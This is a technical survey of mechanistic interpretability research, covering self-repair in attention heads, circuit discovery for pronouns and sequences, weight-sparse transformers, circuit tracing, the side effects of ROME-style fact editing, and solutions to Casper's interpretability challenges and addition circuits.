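$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

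Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to this rescaling, which also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with random samples, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros. Sato's team may well have been right that backup heads appear under any ablation, but the amount of repair measured can still vary with the type used.

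Some of the compensation in IOI also comes from components that suppress the answer less. In 2023 Callum McDougall and colleagues showed that head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, lowers the score of tokens that occur earlier in the text and that the model is already about to predict. They called this copy suppression. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head suppresses it less. The logit of "Mary" therefore recovers somewhat without any head changing its function.

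Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nearly all self-repair works in a similar way. They had four models judge statements true or false, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at $-1$ it favours the wrong one. The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

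$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens. For example, if $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the component contributes 0 in normal operation and 1 when the signal is gone. Someone who only compared the intact and ablated models would conclude that a dormant backup had switched on, although the component followed the same rule in both models.

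Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the method could be applied to followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that self-repair has a single explanation seems too strong for a result based mainly on one true/false task, with components chosen because their outputs promoted or suppressed words about truth. But the result is the most direct answer so far to Nanda's question of why backup heads react, since it suggests that many of them always respond in proportion to the signal.

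It is less clear how the signal reaches them. Ahmad and colleagues found that the size of $\gamma_r$ tended to be larger when the direction the first component writes matched the weights the later one reads with, which supports Nanda's idea that a specific direction matters. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) complicates this for backup heads in Pythia-410M. Completely removing a group of heads made the backups contribute more, but removing only those heads' direct input to the backups did not. Copy-suppression heads did respond to the loss of direct input. The backups in that model therefore seem to depend on an indirect route.

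Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) also made progress in finding backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, they ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and rank heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows. This ranking put a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. These backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, which partly answers problem 2.24.

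### A circuit for pronouns

Problem 2.12 on the list is to find how a model predicts the pronoun "she" after "Lina is a great friend, isn't". This rhetorical question is a convenient test because only the name indicates which pronoun is correct. Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer worked on the problem in January 2023 and were among the winners. Mathwin had looked for the IOI circuit in a Stanford model at the first jam.

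They generated such sentences, marked the important token positions, and made a matching set with "That person" in place of the name, so that the model couldn't infer a gender. They then used Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a program by Conmy. ACDC treats the model as a graph of components and connections and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the activation with the one from the matching sentence. If this changes the model's score on the task by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection, and the parts of the graph that remain at the end form the circuit.

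If the threshold is too low, the program keeps too many connections for anyone to read the result, and if it is too high, the circuit can no longer do the task. Mathwin and Corlouer's main circuit achieved 65% of the full model's performance with 5% of its (head, position) pairs, where each head counts once for every token in the sentence. They also found a circuit that outperformed the full model, which can happen if the deleted parts had worked against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in IOI. Because a circuit can score above 100%, the 65% figure is harder to interpret than it looks.

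Nanda praised the project as "very much the kind of work" the jam was meant to produce and considered the observations about the threshold useful, but thought the 5% figure made the result look better than it was. Most tokens in the sentence probably have nothing to do with the pronoun, and every head at those positions drops out automatically. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a nine-token sentence has 1,296 head-position pairs, and 5% of them is about 65. If only four of the nine positions matter, those 65 pairs are 11% of the pairs that could have been relevant. The IOI paper has the same weakness, since its figure of 1.1% for the size of its circuit also counts pairs at all positions.

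The other objection was that replacing "Lina" with "That person" removes the fact that there is a name, as well as the gender. Nanda suspected that much of the circuit recognised that a name had occurred and a pronoun was due, and that a smaller part looked up the gender. If the baseline were a name of the opposite gender, the general parts would do the same thing in both sentences, and ACDC would delete them. In a discussion of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, one of the paper's authors makes the same point, that "the ablation determines the task".

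The entry found where in the model some of the task is carried out, but not how. ACDC can't show how either, because it only finds connections, and people still have to work out what each component does.

### Continuing sequences

Problem 2.2 is about how models continue familiar sequences, such as "1 2 3 4" or "Monday, Tuesday". A later jam project compared digits with number words. In a note in the online version of the tracker, the contributor reports that several sequence tasks shared components, including head 9.1, which output the next item in the sequence. The contributor also calls the work "rushed and crude".

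In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". They tested each head's weights on eight kinds of sequence and counted a head as a successor head if the correct next item scored highest for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In one Pythia model, the heads relied on features for a number's last digit, so "2", "32" and "February" (the second month) shared a feature.

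A successor head can't continue a sequence by itself, because other components have to detect the sequence. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, traced the rest of the circuit in GPT-2 Small for digits, number words and months. In their account, head 4.4 detects neighbouring members of a sequence, head 7.11 passes this information to the last token, and head 9.1 attends to the latest member and promotes the next one. The MLP in the same layer as 9.1 does most of the computation of that next member. Removing 9.1 from the circuit reduced performance by 35% for digits, 28% for number words and 43% for months. Because these tasks share components, editing how a model handles months could also affect its counting.

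### What a readable model costs

GPT-2's circuits are hard to find partly because nearly every component connects to every other. One suggestion from the first jam was to measure the alignment tax of models that are easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) comes closest to doing this. The researchers trained small transformers with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each component connects to only a few others. They then ablated as much of each model as they could while it still performed a set of simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar average error in predicting text. Ablating only these circuits badly damaged performance, which shows that the models relied on them for the tasks.

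The two kinds of model predict text about equally well in this comparison, so the sparse model's drawbacks are mainly its size and the computation it needs. At a given size, setting more weights to zero makes a model easier to read but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but sparse models still take much more computation to train and run than ordinary ones of similar ability, too much for commercial use. The researchers also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations. If this works well, the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one without replacing it.

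Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a later project on the sparse models. The researchers set a single weight to zero, find the texts on which the output changes, and ask whether a person could write a short program that predicts those texts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. However, one of the tested models was trained only on Python code, which is much more regular than English.

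### Tracing circuits in larger models

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, works on ordinary models. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP using sparse features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, researchers can then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and graph these contributions. In a standard example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, "Austin".

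The original method takes the attention patterns as given. Its graphs can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why a head attended to the first word. This is a serious gap for a task like IOI, where the main question is why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John".

OpenMOSS, a research group, has extended the method to attention, and Lin and colleagues have made it available online for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model about 15 times the size of GPT-2 Small. The extended method also breaks the attention layers into sparse features and lists the pairs of features that cause one position to attend to another. Researchers at Anthropic report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a similar approach was difficult to scale to large numbers of attention heads and that they had no clear measure for comparing versions, so they turned to simpler experiments on parts of the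 problem.

Anthropic has also built *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool for studying attention heads one at a time. It shows how a head in a large model behaves across many texts, much as Neuroscope did for neurons, but a person still has to work out what the head does. Researchers also have to confirm the results of circuit tracing by intervening on the original model, because each graph covers a single prompt and describes a version of the model with imitation parts.

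## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody designed GPT-2's circuits, so researchers have no correct description to compare a proposed circuit with. They can ablate the circuit's parts and check whether the model changes as expected, but a plausible, wrong account may still pass that test. Several jam teams chose questions with known answers, which let them tell more easily when a method was wrong. These answers included a list of facts that an edit should leave unchanged, perfect play in a solved board game, a secret rule, and ordinary arithmetic.

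### Editing one fact

Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Hölscher, who were among the winners in November 2022, tested ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that changes a single fact in a language model without retraining it. Kevin Meng and colleagues had introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). An edit might make the model complete "The Louvre is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Because the researcher picks the new fact, they know what the edit should and should not change.

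ROME first uses a relative of activation patching to find where the model looks the fact up, usually an MLP layer at the last token of the subject ("Louvre"). In that layer, a weight matrix $W$ multiplies an input vector $k$. ROME searches for an output $m$ that would make the model say "Rome", and then changes the matrix so that $k$ produces it:

$$W' = W + (m - Wk)\,u^\top, \qquad u^\top k = 1$$

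Now $W'k = m$. The output for any other input $k'$ shifts in the same direction, by an amount proportional to $u^\top k'$. ROME sets $u$ to keep this product small for typical inputs.

Meng and colleagues tested edits on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, and measured side effects with a score called specificity. The score is based on prompts about related subjects for which the old answer is still right. For example, after an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model gets a prompt about Montesquieu's native language. It passes if it still gives "French" a higher probability than "English". Because the prompt doesn't mention Darrieux, the test can't detect an edit that wrongly changes the model's output whenever her name appears. It also misses changes in the probabilities of any other words.

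The jam team gave the edited model the prompt "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", and the model completed it with "Rome". The team called this a "loud fact" because any mention of the Louvre could trigger the new answer in an unrelated sentence. The equation suggests that this happens because the input $k$ at the word "Louvre" is probably much the same in any sentence. The layer would then write the direction for "Rome" there every time, and later attention heads could carry it to the end of the prompt.

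The edits also failed to change other facts that should have followed from them. After ROME edited the model to say that the Louvre was in Rome, the model did not place it in Italy. After an edit that made Trump Michelle Obama's husband, the model did not name her as Trump's wife. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new fact, seemed at first to handle the Italy case better and produced fewer loud facts, but it also failed on the marriage.

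Nanda called the entry a "clever minimal example" of a gap in the ROME paper's metrics, though he thought those metrics were better than the ones in other papers. He suspected it is much easier to make a model give one new answer to one kind of prompt than to change the information it stores and leave everything else intact.

### From a prompt to a benchmark

The team had proposed a harder score, Specificity+, but had not yet run it at scale. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues ran it at scale in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), a paper for ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact before each old test prompt. The Montesquieu question becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still "French".

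The tests covered three models, from GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) to GPT-J (6 billion). The editing methods were ROME, MEMIT, which spreads the edit over several layers, and a version of fine-tuning limited to small changes in one layer. Each table cell shows the share of prompts passed on CounterFact, then on CounterFact+.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.75 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.52 | 0.83 → 0.63 |
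| Fine-tuning | 0.52 → 0.21 | 0.71 → 0.38 | 0.79 → 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.72 → 0.11 | 0.76 → 0.14 | 0.79 → 0.33 |
| MEMIT | not tested | 0.77 → 0.32 | 0.82 → 0.40 |

Even the unedited model in the first row does worse on CounterFact+, probably because the added sentence contains the wrong answer and models tend to repeat recent words. In GPT-J, ROME's score falls by 46 percentage points, but the unedited model also loses 20. The remaining 26 points are a large side effect of the edit that the old test missed. Fine-tuning moves from last or joint last to first in the two larger models. That doesn't make it the best editing method, because it is worse at carrying the new fact over to reworded questions.

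To catch changes to other words, such as a boost for "Vatican" after the Louvre edit, the researchers also compared the full next-token probabilities before the edit, $P$, and after it, $P^*$:

$$\text{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

This measure is zero if the edit changes nothing. For ROME in GPT-J, it was about five times larger on CounterFact+ than on CounterFact. It was eleven times larger for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times larger for fine-tuning.

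*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) largely answered the objection that the added sentence is an unnatural thing to put before a question. It used questions that mention the subject but not the new answer. If an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the answer to "When was Microsoft founded?" should not change. On such questions, GPT-J gave the edit's new answer (here, "Steve Jobs") an average probability of 0.6% before editing and 54% after a ROME edit. On questions about other subjects, as in the original specificity test, the figure after editing was 2.5%. The fault is therefore mostly tied to the subject's name, as the jam team had thought.

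### Side effects in later work

Newer editing methods still have this problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, using two newer models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After the Darrieux edit, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The models tended to do this even when the edit itself used the wording "is not English". Liu and colleagues conclude that the edit links a name to a word and largely bypasses the meaning of the sentence. They consider this a flaw in the whole approach of finding one decisive place and changing it. Their tests can't establish that, but they do show that high success rates on the usual benchmarks are weak evidence that a model has learned a fact.

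An alternative is to train the model on many generated documents written as if the new fact were true. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), this doesn't always work either, and implanted beliefs that contradict basic knowledge of the world remain brittle.

By 2026, researchers commonly measured side effects over the whole next-token distribution. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies essentially the same formula as the ACL paper to random text and tests whether damage builds up over 100 consecutive edits. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had tested only one edit at a time. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that small shifts in the probabilities of other words may accumulate over many edits, and its method is designed to keep those probabilities stable during the edit.

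Another weakness acknowledged in the ACL paper was that people had found the fault by reading outputs, which is slow. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) presents a method that automates this search by generating descriptions of how two models' outputs differ. In its knowledge-editing comparison, one model (presumably the edited one) repeatedly described people as political exiles, prisoners or assassination victims, often with links to the USSR or Albania, a pattern nobody would have written a test for in advance.

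### Connect Four

Another winning team in November 2022, Amir Sarid and five colleagues, trained a network to play Connect Four. Mathematicians have solved this game, and its winning strategy uses simple rules about the board. The team asked whether the network's activations represent the concepts in those rules.

They used TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The researcher collects positions that show a concept and others that don't, then trains a linear classifier on one layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The direction $v$ that separates them represents the concept. If moving the activations along $v$ raises the score of a move for most positions, the concept seems to count in favour of that move.

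The team reported finding both simple and complex concepts, and said this helped them play better against the network. Nanda liked the idea of using a solved game but wrote that "it doesn't seem like you made much progress", which he attributed partly to TCAV being a hard and messy technique. The solved strategy provides a list of sensible concepts to look for and a standard for judging the network's moves. But finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it to choose moves.

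### Casper's image classifier

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two networks trained on secret rules and challenged others to recover the rules from the networks. Casper thought that researchers in mechanistic interpretability too often picked models and tasks that suited their methods, which they couldn't do with someone else's puzzle. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both networks at the April 2023 jam and finished the write-ups afterwards. Each solution took them about 24 working hours, plus a few days for Heimersheim's further tests.

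The first network sorts images of handwritten digits into class 0 and class 1. Casper revealed that the rule was simple, that the network followed it on 95.58% of test images, and that one particular image, a handwritten "1", might help. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes how the two researchers found the rule:

1. They took the 200 neurons just before the output and projected their activations onto the two directions of greatest variation. The images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms.
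2. For each neuron, they generated an image that activated it strongly. Many of these looked like a "1" and others like its negative, with light and dark swapped.
3. They ran the hint image through the network, and it landed at the far end of one arm. Its negative lay along the other.
4. By trial and error, they found a formula that separated the classes. It multiplies each pixel $x_j$ of an image by the matching pixel $c_j$ of the hint minus one half, and adds up the results. Images with a middling total are class 0, and those with a high or low total are class 1.

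This formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. Casper's actual rule used the total difference in brightness between an image and the hint: small and large differences meant class 1, and medium ones class 0. The two rules are almost the same. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every pixel of the hint is exactly 0 or 1, then

$$\sum_j |x_j - c_j| = \sum_j c_j - 2\sum_j x_j\left(c_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

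so the difference falls in a straight line as the total rises. A real handwritten digit has some grey pixels, which makes the match slightly inexact.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested the mechanism by ablating neurons. They had counted 48 neurons that detect the "1", 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing. Setting activations to zero gave misleading results, because zero was not the resting level of the negative detectors and so pushed almost every image into class 1. They instead set each neuron to its lowest activation. Ablating the "1" detectors this way reduced performance to chance on images resembling the "1" and barely affected the others. Ablating the negative detectors had the same effect on images resembling the negative.

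The last check was causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if an image should leave the "1" detectors inactive, their activations can be replaced with those from any other image that should also leave them inactive. With all such replacements made at once, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

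In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for the field. Casper regretted giving the image as a hint, because it had let one other person guess the rule without looking inside the network. Finding the right rule is therefore weak evidence that the methods were necessary. The ablations and scrubbing are better evidence that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn understood the network.

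### Casper's transformer

The second network is a one-layer transformer that takes two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, each from 0 to 112, and outputs 0 or 1. It was trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly. The second part of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* explains the network by simplifying one component at a time.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first fixed every attention head's pattern at its average. The simplified model agreed with the original on 92.9% of pairs. In this version, the vector that reaches the MLP is just a constant plus one contribution from $x$ and one from $y$. Only two directions in that vector seemed to matter, so each amounts to a score that adds a number looked up for $x$ to a number looked up for $y$. The model outputs 1 if both scores are high enough:

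$$a_1(x) + b_1(y) > t_1 \quad\text{and}\quad a_2(x) + b_2(y) > t_2$$

The MLP computes the "and". Four lookup lists and two thresholds reproduce 91.5% of the original model's labels. Causal scrubbing of the original model preserved about 94%, but it tested only the steps after attention.

This contains no trace of the rule Casper wrote. That rule compares $x^2$ with $200\sqrt{y}$ and $y^2$ with $600\sqrt{x}$, adds a term that repeats as $x^{1.5}$ grows, makes an exception for some pairs, and outputs 1 unless the total is negative. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that nobody could work out the rule from the weights because the network had never learned it. The network had mostly memorised its training pairs in compressed form and filled in the gaps. They didn't count this as a failure, since the aim was to understand the network.

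Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". The explanation was thorough, but it did not include the rule or explain why the network's mistakes cluster along the curved boundaries between the classes. Casper also concluded, more pessimistically, that many networks may interpolate between examples instead of learning a neat program, in which case even an excellent account of the mechanism may teach people little about the subject the network was trained on.

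A few months later, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* offered a different explanation. If the pairs are arranged in a grid with one row for each $x$, each row is either all one class or switches class once or twice. The post argues that the network uses $x$ to learn each row's pattern and $y$ to learn roughly where the class switches. Four of the network's 1,024 neurons are enough to match 98.7% of its outputs. Leaving just two of the eight attention heads free raises agreement with the original network from 92.9% to 98.9%, so attention matters more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected. Their scrubbing test could not have detected this because it started after the attention step.

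Casper found the new account compelling too, and noted that the two accounts described the same process quite differently. They may be partly compatible, since one mainly describes the vectors entering the MLP and the other its neurons. Casper's rule can't show which account is more accurate, because it specifies how the pairs should be labelled, not how this network labels them.

### Addition

Nanda's list includes two problems on addition. Problem 3.8 is to explain how a small transformer adds five-digit numbers, and 2.37 is about two-digit sums in large language models. Philip Quirke's work on Problem 3.8 began at a jam, though apparently not one of the three. In *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*, Quirke (2023) calls the event "Interpretability 3.0", which was probably the July 2023 jam. In his entry, which included no experiments, he hypothesized that the network learns separate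 small tasks for each column, such as adding two digits, checking whether they produce a carry, and checking whether they sum to 9.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, then tested this on a one-layer model with three attention heads. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it can't start with the units and carry leftwards as people do. It has to work out each digit's carry separately by looking at the columns to the right. If $s_i$ is the sum of the two digits in column $i$, counted from the units at 0, the answer digit is

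$$A_i = (s_i + c_i) \bmod 10$$

where the carry $c_i$ is 1 if $s_{i-1} \geq 10$, or if $s_{i-1} = 9$ and $s_{i-2} \geq 10$, and 0 otherwise.

To find the thousands digit in 11811 + 22222 = 34033, one head adds 1 and 2 to get 3. Another detects the carry from the hundreds, where 8 + 2 = 10. The third head checks the tens, where 1 + 2 = 3 doesn't affect the thousands digit. The MLP combines the three results into 3 + 1 = 4. The hundreds digit is 0 because 8 + 2 ends in 0 and the tens produce no carry.

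The rule uses only the previous two columns, so it should fail when a carry starts further back. In 445 + 555, the units make 10 and both other columns make 9, so the carry has to pass through two columns to reach the thousands, and the rule gives 000 instead of 1000. The model had a high error on such sums, even though the training data included extra examples of them. Ablations also supported the division of labour. On sums without carries, replacing the output of the head that adds the digits with its average raised the error from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. The role of the MLP is less certain because Quirke and Barez inferred it without testing it directly. A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), examined 49 small models and found that the accurate ones had converged on the same algorithm.

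The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* lists Quirke's explanation under both problems, but large models seem to add differently. GPT-J, for instance, reads most two-digit numbers as single tokens, so it has no columns to line up. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in 2025 that it places numbers on circles, and Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a group of components in a language model that adds with such circles. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $\theta_n = 2\pi n/T$, and adding two numbers means adding their angles:

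$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

A circle with period 10 gives the last digit. One with period 100 gives the approximate value of a two-digit number, but 16, 17 and 18 lie close together on it, so a feature for whether a number is odd or even helps to tell them apart. Nanda had found a similar method in a small model trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

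Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) also found separate paths in a larger model. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Mistakes on longer sums suggest that models handle digits partly independently. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a language model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834.
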